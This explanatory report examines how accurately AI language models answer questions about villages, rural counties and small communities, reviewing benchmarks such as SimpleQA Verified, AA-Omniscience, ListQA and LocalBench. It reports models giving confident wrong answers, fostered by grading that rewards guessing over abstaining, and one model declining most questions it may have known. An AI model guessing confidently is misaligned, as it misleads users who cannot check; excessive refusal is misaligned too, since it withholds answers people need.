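# Measuring how accurately AI models answer questions about small places and local communities

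## What local factuality is and why general benchmarks miss it

AI language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about almost any place, including villages of a few hundred people. Factuality is whether the checkable claims in a model's answer are true. Local factuality is whether such claims are true in answers about a particular place, including its history, institutions, offices and services, and the people who run them. The hard cases are small places, meaning villages, small towns, rural counties and neighbourhoods about which people have published little. Thousands of readers can correct a wrong date for a capital city, but the only person who sees a wrong date for a village may be the one who asked because they did not know it.

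*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a test of 1,000 short factual questions, includes one about the exact date on which Tipacoque, a municipality in the Colombian department of Boyacá, was created, and gives the answer as 28 November 1968. A model that replies with that date is correct, and one that replies that it doesn't have the date has abstained. A model that gives a wrong date, say 4 March 1951, without expressing any doubt has made a confident error. A user who doesn't already know the answer will find the wrong date as convincing as the right one.

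Testers disagree on how to mark a hedged guess, which falls between abstention and confident error. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, counts any answer that contradicts the reference answer as incorrect, hedged or not. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is more lenient. Its marking instructions include an example reply that disclaims knowledge and then names two candidates, one of them right, and they class it as no attempt. An answer marked "incorrect" on a leaderboard is therefore not always a confident error, and a local test has to decide how to mark hedged guesses before anyone marks an answer.

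Marking needs an answer key, the set of reference answers with their sources and dates. It also needs a record of the answer rate, the share of questions to which the model gives a substantive answer instead of abstaining, because accuracy alone does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the AA-Omniscience questions and got 67.2% right. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 72.6%, a figure the company calls the hallucination rate. Per 1,000 questions, that is 672 right answers, about 238 wrong, 66 abstentions and about two dozen partly right. A model that gave the same 672 right answers and abstained on the other 328 questions would have the same accuracy but be much safer to consult about a village.

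Scores also depend on whether the model can search the web. Without search, it answers only from what it learned in training, which researchers call parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience both run with search off, so their scores measure recall, and an assistant that can search may do better or worse. Recall is weakest in the long tail, the many facts that each appear rarely in training text, which includes most facts about small places.

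### How general benchmarks choose their questions

Human annotators wrote SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time, and writers could not meet this requirement by adding "as of 2023". The writer supplied a web page to support the answer. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed and their sources came from at least two different web domains. The writer also looked at replies from four OpenAI models and abandoned the question unless at least one reply was wrong. Wei and colleagues report that Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

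Haas and colleagues, at Google, then cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed questions until no two relied on the same reference page, and then removed near-duplicates. They singled out a cluster of 119 questions, 2.7% of the original set, about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They kept the Tipacoque question but removed those on Motavita and Turbo. This makes sense for a general test, because a model's score shouldn't depend heavily on one annotator's interest in Colombian municipalities. But the repetition was useful for testing local knowledge, because asking the same question about many municipalities lets an evaluator see which of them the model gets wrong.

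Two further cuts are relevant to small places. The team dropped 809 questions because the reference pages belonged to publishers that restrict AI companies' crawlers, and they noted that niche facts may appear on very few websites. They also dropped questions whose sources supported more than one answer. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.6, on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones. Google has since moved on to Gemini 4, so that score is a historical baseline.

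AA-Omniscience covers six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science with engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of United States wages, and picked 42 topics within them. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew facts from authoritative and recent publications, turned them into 6,000 questions, and filtered out ambiguous and easy ones. The models under test had no tools and were instructed that admitting ignorance was better than giving a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English and that many sources come from English-speaking countries.

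Scores on this test have climbed fast. Its main index runs from −100 to 100 and rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves abstentions neutral. In November 2025 the top score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the best accuracy was 39%. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but the change of questions cannot explain the rise, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Models have become better at recalling published professional knowledge, and some have become much better at abstaining. The index does not measure whether they have improved equally on questions about villages.

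### What the rules leave out

Requiring sources to agree excludes many local facts. Suppose a village school closed in the 1970s, and the only evidence of the date is a box of council minutes and the memories of former pupils. No web page supports an answer, so nobody writes the question. If a local history site gives 1974 and the county's website gives 1976, the question fails for ambiguity. Requiring web sources, and requiring them to agree, helps keep wrong answers out of the answer key, where they would make the benchmark misleading. But together these rules mean that the benchmark tests models only on well-documented facts.

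General benchmarks also miss local facts because they depend on encyclopedias. SimpleQA tends strongly toward facts found in them, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes this a rule for its search-off test, FACTS Parametric, which includes only questions whose answers Wikipedia explicitly supports. The test also started from questions that had interested many users. These choices were meant to select facts that a model had probably seen in training, so that a wrong answer would show a failure of recall. Recall is a fair thing to measure, but the test omits the most typical situation for a small place, in which the fact was probably never in the model's training data and the only good answer is to abstain.

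Choosing topics by wages leaves no obvious room for subjects without a market, such as a parish's flood history or the succession of chairmen at an irrigation association. Local facts do get in when a profession has published them. AA-Omniscience includes case law because lawyers need it, and one of its marking examples concerns a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The farm was in Faulkner County, but the sample wrong answer puts it in Polk County, which is a clear example of a confident error about a rural place.

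SimpleQA's ban on questions whose answers change may matter most in practice. It excludes things residents and visitors want to know, such as who the clerk is now, when the clinic opens and whether the ferry still runs.

A high score on SimpleQA may not carry over to questions about small places, even if most of its questions are about obscure facts. Larger models do tend to recall more of everything, but Jackson and colleagues found that no model led in all six domains, and that Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. They conclude that anyone with a specialised use needs a test in that speciality. If an overall score is a poor guide to law or medicine, on which their benchmark has many questions, it is likely to be a worse guide to villages, on which it has next to none. The difficulty filters also remove questions that models find easy, so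 a score of 68% doesn't estimate how often the model is right in ordinary use, whether about a city or a hamlet.

### How an average hides a local failure

Some questions about small places get through the rules all the same, as Tipacoque did. They then disappear into the total. Take an invented test of 1,000 questions, of which 20 concern small places. The model misses 8 of those 20, an error rate of 40%. It misses 49 of the other 980, or 5%. That makes 57 errors in 1,000, and the published error rate is 5.7%. In general

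$$E = w\,e_s + (1-w)\,e_r$$

where $E$ is the overall error rate, $w$ the share of questions about small places, $e_s$ the error rate on those and $e_r$ the error rate on the rest. Here $0.02 \times 0.40 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.057$.

The share $w$ caps how much small places can affect the overall error rate. If the model had missed none of the 20 questions about small places, its overall rate would be 4.9%; if it had missed all of them, the rate would be 6.9%. A model can also rank lower overall even though it would serve a villager far better. For example, a second model that misses only 2 of the 20 but 58 of the other 980 has an overall error rate of 6.0%, which places it below the first. Headline indexes reduce the influence of small places further by averaging several tests together. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience, now reduced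 to 3,000 questions, makes up 15% of the company's Intelligence Index. If 2% of its questions were about small places, they would account for 0.3% of the index. None of the other eight tests in the index is about places in the way that LocalBench is, with its questions on United States counties.

The same thing happens with real data. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark that two Amazon researchers published in October, tests whether models can recall several facts at once, such as all the films that won a given award between two dates. Annotators wrote its 9,045 questions from Wikipedia tables about popular entities. Of these, 7,049 concern the United States, and North America makes up 78% of the set. The researchers ran 34 models with search off, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and broke the scores down by continent. Models did best on the Americas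 and Europe and worst on Africa and Asia, regardless of maker or size. But the paper notes that the weakest regions "contribute minimally to the aggregate".

The country counts in ListQA show how little a region can affect the overall score. African countries have about 285 questions between them, roughly 3% of the set, so a model that went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right would raise its overall score by about three points. The African score hides differences between countries in the same way, because South Africa and Egypt supply 240 of the 285 questions, while Kenya has five and Nigeria three. ListQA demonstrates the problem for continents and offers no evidence about villages, because its annotators looked for popular entities, but there is no reason to expect the problem to be less severe for smaller places.

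On the same benchmark, the best model without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 out of 100. Giving models the Wikipedia page behind each question raised their scores by between 34 and 65 points; Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7. They mostly lacked the facts, not the ability to do the task. Small places that have no Wikipedia page can't be helped in this way.

### Wrong facts, stereotypes and language

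Complaints about how AI models handle a place often mix three faults that need different tests. Local factuality concerns one of them, wrong facts, which are claims that a record or a knowledgeable resident can contradict. For example, an answer might say that a clinic closed in 2019 when it closed in 2009.

Stereotyping is a separate problem from factual error. An answer that describes a hill village as sleepy, devout and wary of strangers may offend residents even if it contains nothing that could be checked against a register. Comparing answers with an answer key can reveal a wrong date for a clinic's closure, however respectful the prose, but it can't reveal a stereotype. To study stereotyping, researchers have to compare descriptions of many places and ask people how they judge them.

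Poor performance in a community's language is a different fault from poor knowledge of the community. Artificial Analysis measures language performance separately from its main index, with general-knowledge questions in 16 languages, including Yoruba, Swahili and Burmese. A good score in Yoruba is weak evidence that a model knows about any particular Yoruba-speaking town. In practice the two faults are hard to separate. ListQA's questions are all in English, while the record on many regions exists mainly in local languages, so its low scores for Africa and Asia may reflect missing knowledge of those regions, thin coverage of them in English, or both. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran make this point and add that asking in local languages would reduce the confusion without removing it, because a model's weakness in the language would also lower the score.

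## Why models know less about small places and still answer

A model makes a confident error about a village when it doesn't produce the right fact, either because it never learned it or because it can't recall it, but answers anyway. The causes of these two failures lead to different patterns of wrong answers, so an evaluator can often tell why a model failed as well as how often.

### How often a fact appears in training text

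How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Human annotators who could read the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions weren't simply harder. The team also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that repetition itself improves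 recall.

In that study, when very few documents mentioned the subject and answer together, the number that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. A village may appear on thousands of weather and property pages, and the model's training data may still not include the date its school closed.

BLOOM dates from 2022, and models have grown much better since. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, note that Sun and colleagues' Head-to-Tail study found the same decline from common to rare facts across a range of models, and they tested whether it persists. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models of known size they fitted the formula

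$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}P + 0.46\log_{10}S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. By its coefficients, ten times as much writing on a topic helps about as much as doubling the size of the model.

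The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. This contrast is limited evidence, because the model's scores across all 24 topics had almost no correlation with the amount of writing, as most of them were already high. Larger models still seem to have the problem, but on more obscure topics. The study also tested references rather than facts about places.

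In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on some 1,300 factual questions graded by obscurity. Among open models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, and newer models were no more accurate than older ones of the same size. When asked what year a place was founded, the share of models that answered correctly was 31 percentage points lower than expected from the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the place. There were only 44 such questions, but Li's explanation is plausible: the founding date typically appears in one "History" section, while other pages mention the town for its weather, sports or transport. Models did better than expected on academic journals, because every citation of an article repeats the journal's name.

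A model may also store a fact that it can't retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the text leading up to it, could complete the statement or answer a question about it. They then asked about the fact without the text. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages, against 99.5% from the most-read fifth. But without reasoning first, it recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, against 84.6% from the most-read. Letting it reason before answering raised the first figure by about 20 points and the second by about 11.

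This is good news for places with a Wikipedia page. It is much weaker evidence about a village whose history isn't online, because the test used only facts from Wikipedia, and reasoning rarely recovered facts a model hadn't stored.

Either failure would make a model less accurate on small places than on large ones when the questions are otherwise the same. To tell them apart, an evaluator can repeat a failed question several times with reasoning switched on. If the model consistently gives the right answer, it probably knew the fact but had failed to recall it, whereas if its answers vary, it probably never knew the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. The test isn't conclusive, because a model can also repeat the same wrong guess.

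### Uneven text about places

If models best recall what their training text repeats most, their knowledge of small places depends on how much of that text is about them. *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models* (Decoupes and Guille, 2026) gives the often-cited figure that only 18.7% of documents in Common Crawl, a huge free archive of web pages that feeds many training sets, can be tied to a location. It adds that urban, prosperous and English-speaking areas are clearly overrepresented.

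The number comes from *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (Ilyankou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which measured something narrower, the share of documents containing street addresses or map coordinates. The team sampled 119,700 documents from three releases of the archive, used Gemini 1.5 Flash to look for both, and reviewed its findings by hand. They found addresses or coordinates in 18.7% of the documents and took this as a sign that such data is "fairly well represented", which is nearly the opposite of how the later paper uses the number.

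Their definition also suits villages poorly. It counts a web template with the filler address "123 Main Street" but not a parish history that names every farm without giving a street address. They didn't compare urban with rural places, so the 18.7% figure supports no claim about villages. They found that English was the main language of about 45% of the documents, which puts communities that write in smaller languages at a disadvantage.

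Adding more text of the same kind may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections that different teams had assembled in different ways, and found that a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others. Rank correlations between the collections, based on the number of relevant documents per trivia question, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 (1 would mean an identical ordering).

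Some facts about a village also appear in more text than others. A model should do well on facts that many pages repeat, such as the county the village is in, and badly on facts that appear only once, such as the year the chapel closed. An evaluator can check this by recording how many independent web pages state the answer to each question. If errors are much more common when one page or none states the answer, a lack of text is the likely cause.

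Some errors about places may have causes other than a lack of text. Decoupes and Guille asked 29 open models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. Some of the Mistral and Llama models left out the minus sign that marks longitudes west of Greenwich, which put towns in Brittany east of it. The error was largest for the towns nearest the tip of Brittany, and more text about those towns would not obviously have fixed it.

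### Filling gaps from similar places

A model that lacks a fact about one village has still learned a lot about others, and its answer tends to follow what is usual for them. *The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this happens. The researchers audited GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with 20.3 million queries between March and May 2025. Each query named two places and asked which had more of some quality, for example which country was safer or had better bread, and the instructions made the model pick one. The researchers asked every question twice, with the order of the places reversed, and ranked places by how consistently the model chose them.

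They derived five types of bias from these rankings. The first two columns below summarise their account, and the other two extend it to factual questions about a village, which the audit didn't test.

| Type of bias | Example from the audit | Error to expect about a village | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability: easily collected text dominates | France came first for "artsy" people, and much of Africa ranked near the bottom | The answer repeats what outsiders wrote and omits what residents know | Claims from tourist or government pages are right, but local institutions are missing |
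| Pattern: the most frequent word associations win | São Paulo ranked as "smarter" than Amazonas | The commonest answer for places of that kind replaces the true one | The same wrong answer turns up for several villages |
| Averaging: many accounts shrink to one, or a single strand stands for everything | Iran came first for poetry | The village gets its region's typical history | The answer would suit the next village equally well |
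| Trope: familiar clichés pass as description | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", came first for "vibes" | A coastal village acquires a fishing fleet it never had | The claim matches the place's image and contradicts its records |
| Proxy: something countable stands in for something that isn't | Countries known for start-ups and venture capital ranked high for entrepreneurial spirit | The answer infers a working clinic from the size of the population | The evidence offered concerns a different matter |

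The audit explains mechanisms and does not measure factual error. It asked for comparative judgements, many of which have no right answer, and Kerche and colleagues warn against reading the rankings as correct or incorrect. They describe the typology as their own interpretation, and they had no access to the training data needed to confirm it. The smallest British cities they included had more than 100,000 people and the smallest American ones more than 250,000. Applying the typology to a village of 300 is a guess, though averaging seems likely to get worse when less has been written about a place. In the audit, one well-known aspect of a country could decide its rank when there was little other information.

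Ambiguous names are a related problem. Li checked the harder questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and found that about 12% were ambiguous because they gave only a name. One asked when Putnam was founded without saying which Putnam. Shared names also appear to weaken recall. Among the computer scientists in Li's test, models recognised those with common East Asian names about half as often as those with distinctive names, after allowing for citation counts. Li didn't run that comparison for places, but many villages share a name with a larger town.

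An evaluator can look for substitution by checking each wrong answer against neighbouring villages, places with the same name and the regional norm. If the model gives the founding date of another Putnam, it has mixed up two places. If it puts a farm in the wrong county of the right state, as in the Arkansas example from AA-Omniscience, it may have substituted a more familiar neighbour. This check works only if the question names the county and state (or their equivalents). Otherwise the evaluator may mark a reasonable reading of a vague question as an error.

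### Why a model answers instead of abstaining

None of this explains why the model doesn't say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues give a two-part explanation, with one part about learning from text and the other about tests.

Some facts, such as a person's birthday or the day a village school closed, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text and has had no further training, will make errors on such facts if it imitates the text well, even if that text contains no errors. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and as false otherwise. They show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, which is high for facts that follow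 no pattern.

As a rule of thumb, the error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many facts about small places must also appear only once, although nobody outside the AI companies can count them in the training data of the leading models.

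Later training could teach the model to abstain, but common tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Over 100 questions about villages, a model that always guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time, would on average score 10 points and make 90 false statements. A model that always abstains would make no false statements but score zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. Penalising wrong answers reduces the advantage of guessing.

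The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how much the tests have shaped any company's models. Li's results suggest that training choices matter a lot. On the hardest questions, when GPT-4.1 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one instead of declining 98–99% of the time. The figure was 3–4% for the small versions of GPT-5, 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models, and 11% on average for Anthropic's Claude models. So guessing isn't inevitable in language models, and one model's result is of little use for predicting another's.

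Models can also abstain too often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in one difficult tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Sonnet 4's overall accuracy was 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for 3.7 Sonnet. Li suspects that Sonnet 4 could have recalled many of the facts it declined to give, but the test can't confirm this.

If a model is guessing, we should expect its wrong answers to be precise and look ordinary. This is especially likely with years, because any plausible year fits the sentence. On Li's questions, models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of those about founding years but fewer than 1% of those about capitals. The clearest sign of guessing is that a model answers as many questions about villages as about cities but gets far fewer right. If its answer rate falls along with its knowledge, it is abstaining roughly where it should. The evaluator can spoil this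 comparison by telling the model to reply with only a year, which leaves it no way to abstain. The audit's prompts similarly gave GPT-4o-mini no way to decline to choose.

### What search cannot supply

Many assistants can now look things up before they answer, which can make what a model remembers about a village less important. Kandpal and colleagues found that a model depends much less on repetition in its training text when a retrieval system gives it a relevant document, and the models in ListQA improved greatly once they had the right Wikipedia page.

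But search helps only if someone has published a document with the answer. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval still worked somewhat less well for facts that few documents mention, and Kerche and colleagues expect it to have the same gaps as the archives it draws on. Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds no certain answer. The pages it finds may also be poor, including some on sites written by AI systems.

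For many villages, the missing material has never been online. It may be a burial register in the vestry or a bus timetable taped to a shop window. Even a very good model cannot find these through web search.

Asking the same questions with search off and then on helps separate the causes of errors. An error that disappears with search on was a failure of recall, and better search or more reasoning may be enough to prevent it. If the error remains even though a reliable page states the answer, the model either didn't find the page or misread it. If the evaluator can't find such a page either, the problem is in the public record, and the model should say it found no source and suggest who might hold one, such as the parish clerk or the county archive.

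## How large the gap is between countries and within them

Researchers have measured the gap between countries several times and found that it is large. Within countries, they have mostly measured how well models answer local questions overall, without comparing villages with cities, so the rural gap is much harder to estimate.

### Gaps between countries

The cleanest comparison is also the oldest. Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, asked 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2, for 11 World Bank statistics, such as unemployment and access to electricity, in about 200 countries. Each model got the same questions about every country, 2,225 in all, so the choice of questions can't explain a difference between countries. They measured error as

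$$\text{error} = \frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the model's figure and $b$ is the World Bank's. If unemployment is 12% and a model answers 8%, the error is 4/12, or 0.33. The average error was 0.32 for North America and about 1.5 times as high for sub-Saharan Africa, and all 20 models had a regional gap. The instructions told models to reply with a number and nothing else, and the analysis left out replies without one. The result therefore describes how wrong the answers were and doesn't cover abstention.

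*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) found gaps in later models too. It tested nine models in April 2025, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, on questions about news events. A model wrote the questions from news reports cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events in 22 countries. For 12 of the countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for places such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Training data for some of the models stopped in 2023, but leaving out events from that year onwards only reduced the largest gap to 40 points. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the size of a country's economy and only 0.15 with its population.

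Each country has different questions, which may not be equally difficult. Wikipedia listed 3,843 events for the United States and 185 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If the Congolese list contains only the biggest events, its questions should be easier, and the real gap may be wider than 41 points. The Congolese sample is also small, with 144 questions in English, 31 of them about events before 2023.

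Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, asked three models to label 600 statements from news coverage as true, false or unclear. The statements came from six regions, 100 from each, and half were false. The tests ran between October 2024 and January 2025. Given only the statement, GPT-4o was correct on 74.7% of statements from the Global North (here North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific) and 55.3% of those from the Global South. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.0% and 77.7%, and Llama 3.3 scored 89.0% and 75.3%. The gap was therefore between 14 and 19 points.

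The paper's headline figure is that accuracy was 29.5% higher for the Global North. This is an average of ratios across three models and three set-ups. The average difference across the same nine comparisons is about 13 percentage points. This difference would be larger without the set-up in which the models received the article that settled the claim, because there they scored between 97% and 100% for every region and the gap almost disappeared.

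In another set-up the models could consult Wikipedia, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 32.8%. The scoring counts "unclear" as a wrong answer, and GPT-4o gave that verdict on 396 of the 600 statements, far more often than it did without Wikipedia. It gave the opposite of the right verdict on only 7, compared with 26 without Wikipedia. Coelho and colleagues don't break these verdicts down by region, so we can't tell how much of the gap between North and South comes from confident errors and how much from abstentions.

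The United States or North America ranks at or near the top in all three studies. National averages can't show whether models answer questions about a county in rural Montana as accurately as questions about Manhattan.

### How LocalBench tests knowledge of counties

Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026), in *LOCALBENCH*, wrote a test for places inside one country and presented it at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. It has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 American states. They come from three kinds of source:

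- Official and other published statistics supplied 6,120 questions, covering 34 indicators in each of 180 counties. Half ask for a number, such as median household income, and half ask how two counties compare.
- Local forums on Reddit supplied 4,000 questions, from threads posted between January 2024 and March 2025.
- Local news supplied 4,662 questions, from articles published between April 2020 and December 2021.

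The statistical part covers 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties. Rural counties are those with codes 7 to 9 on a federal scale of 1 to 9. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the Reddit and news questions. A smaller model, which the team had trained on questions labelled by people, then removed any that were vague, subjective or not tied to a place.

One of the news questions is about the year a climate programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Glacier National Park (2005). The question's background text presents it as news from Missoula County, but the park is in Flathead and Glacier counties. A question taken from one county's newspaper can therefore be about a place outside that county.

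The team sorted the questions using a framework from an earlier study, Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025), *A Turing Test for "Localness"*. The framework divides what makes someone local into three domains, which contain seven dimensions and 88 finer components. The physical domain covers living in a place and moving around it, the cognitive domain covers knowledge of its history, culture and environment, and the relational domain covers ties to its people and attachment to the place itself. People in that study judged how authentically local a piece of writing seemed, and they found that models' answers often read like research, without the anecdotes of someone who had lived there.

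The framework fits that study better than it fits a test of facts. LocalBench's temporal presence dimension is meant to capture long residence, but one of its indicators is the number of arts and recreation businesses without employees per 1,000 residents. Of the 838 questions in its emotional connection dimension, 720 come from statistics. Few lifelong residents could answer questions like these. A low score on them means that a model hasn't memorised a table of county figures, which is a real limitation but weak evidence of whether it knows the place as a resident would.

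### What LocalBench found

Gao and colleagues tested 11 models with search off and two of those again with search on, giving 13 sets of results. The table shows outcomes per 100 questions. Right answers are the published accuracy scores. Wrong answers are the published answer rate minus accuracy, which assumes that accuracy is a share of all questions, including those a model didn't answer.

| Model | Non-numerical: right | Wrong | No answer | Numerical: right | Wrong | No answer |
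|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 66.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 33.6 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1, search on | 35.6 | 57.3 | 7.1 | 15.5 | 76.5 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | 56.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 92.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, search on | 56.8 | 34.9 | 8.3 | 12.8 | 87.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.7 | 56.3 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 82.8 | 8.8 |
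| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 60.3 | 0.0 | 7.1 | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3 | 72.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.7 | 72.0 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 94.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.0 | 71.7 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.5 | 72.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9 | 76.7 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 24.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on non-numerical questions (56.8%) and GPT-4.1 had the best on numerical questions (15.5%), both with search on. With search off, models almost never abstained on the non-numerical questions, even though the instructions allowed them to express uncertainty. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current models would probably do better, since scores on AA-Omniscience have climbed quickly, but we can't infer from that how much better.

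GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both answered 6.2% of numerical questions correctly, but GPT-4o gave far fewer wrong answers. It declined to answer six questions in ten and gave about 34 wrong figures per 100 questions, while GPT-4.1 answered every question and gave about 94. GPT-4o was therefore safer for someone who wants a figure for their own county and can't check it, although Gao and colleagues treat its low answer rate as a weakness and call it "systematic avoidance of numerical reasoning".

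The numerical scores are low partly because an answer counts as right only if it is within 2% of the official figure. If the average journey to work in a county takes 25 minutes, an answer of 26 is marked wrong. The published scores treat such near misses the same as answers that are far off, so they can't show how often a user would have been seriously misled.

The non-numerical scores, however, may overstate how much the models know. Some 3,060 of the statistical questions ask how two counties compare, and these appear to make up about a quarter of the non-numerical group. If each has only two possible answers, a model that guessed would get about half of them right, which would add about 13 points to its overall non-numerical score. Lucky guesses would then account for much of the Qwen models' scores of 23% to 28%.

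The confidence that models reported was a poor guide to which of their answers about counties were right. Gao and colleagues correlated each model's reported confidence with the automated judge's verdicts. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that it carried no information. The correlation was 0.29 for GPT-4.1, 0.43 for GPT-4o and −0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model with search off, yet a user who trusted only its more confident answers would have gained nothing. These figures don't fully describe calibration, because a correlation near zero can also arise when a model reports nearly the same confidence every time.

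### Checking LocalBench's claims against its tables

According to the paper's abstract, search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points and reduced the GPT series' accuracy by 11.4 points. The Gemini figure compares two different models, Gemini 2.5 Pro with search (56.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash without it (43.2%). Search improved Pro's own accuracy by 4.3 points. Gao and colleagues also report a gain of 5.3 points on numerical questions, but this too compares Pro with Flash. Pro scored 12.8% on those questions both with and without search.

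Accuracy alone understates how much search helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on the non-numerical questions. With search, the model gave 4.3 more right answers per 100, but its wrong answers fell further, from about 48 to 35 per 100, because it also abstained on some questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The drop in wrong answers matters more to a user than the extra right ones.

The 11.4-point loss is a fair comparison because it compares GPT-4.1 with and without search, but it covers only the non-numerical questions. On numerical questions, search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 9.3 points, from 6.2% to 15.5%. This is the best result in the table, and it contradicts a statement in the paper's text that no model exceeded 12.8%. GPT-4.1 was also the only OpenAI model the team tested with search, so the result can't represent a whole series. The statistical appendix also mistakenly gives Gemini 2.5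 Pro the same effect size relative to GPT-4.1 with and without search, though its lead is 5.5 points in one case and 9.8 in the other.

Gao and colleagues also argue, based on the Qwen family, that larger models are no better at local knowledge and that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, do worse. On non-numerical questions, the four larger Qwen models are within 0.7 points of one another, and the published margins of error for the 235B and 30B versions overlap almost entirely. The 30B version, which is a mixture-of-experts model, has the highest of these scores. On numerical questions, the largest model did best. These results are at least as consistent with a small benefit from size as with no benefit, and Li found a benefit in a much larger comparison.

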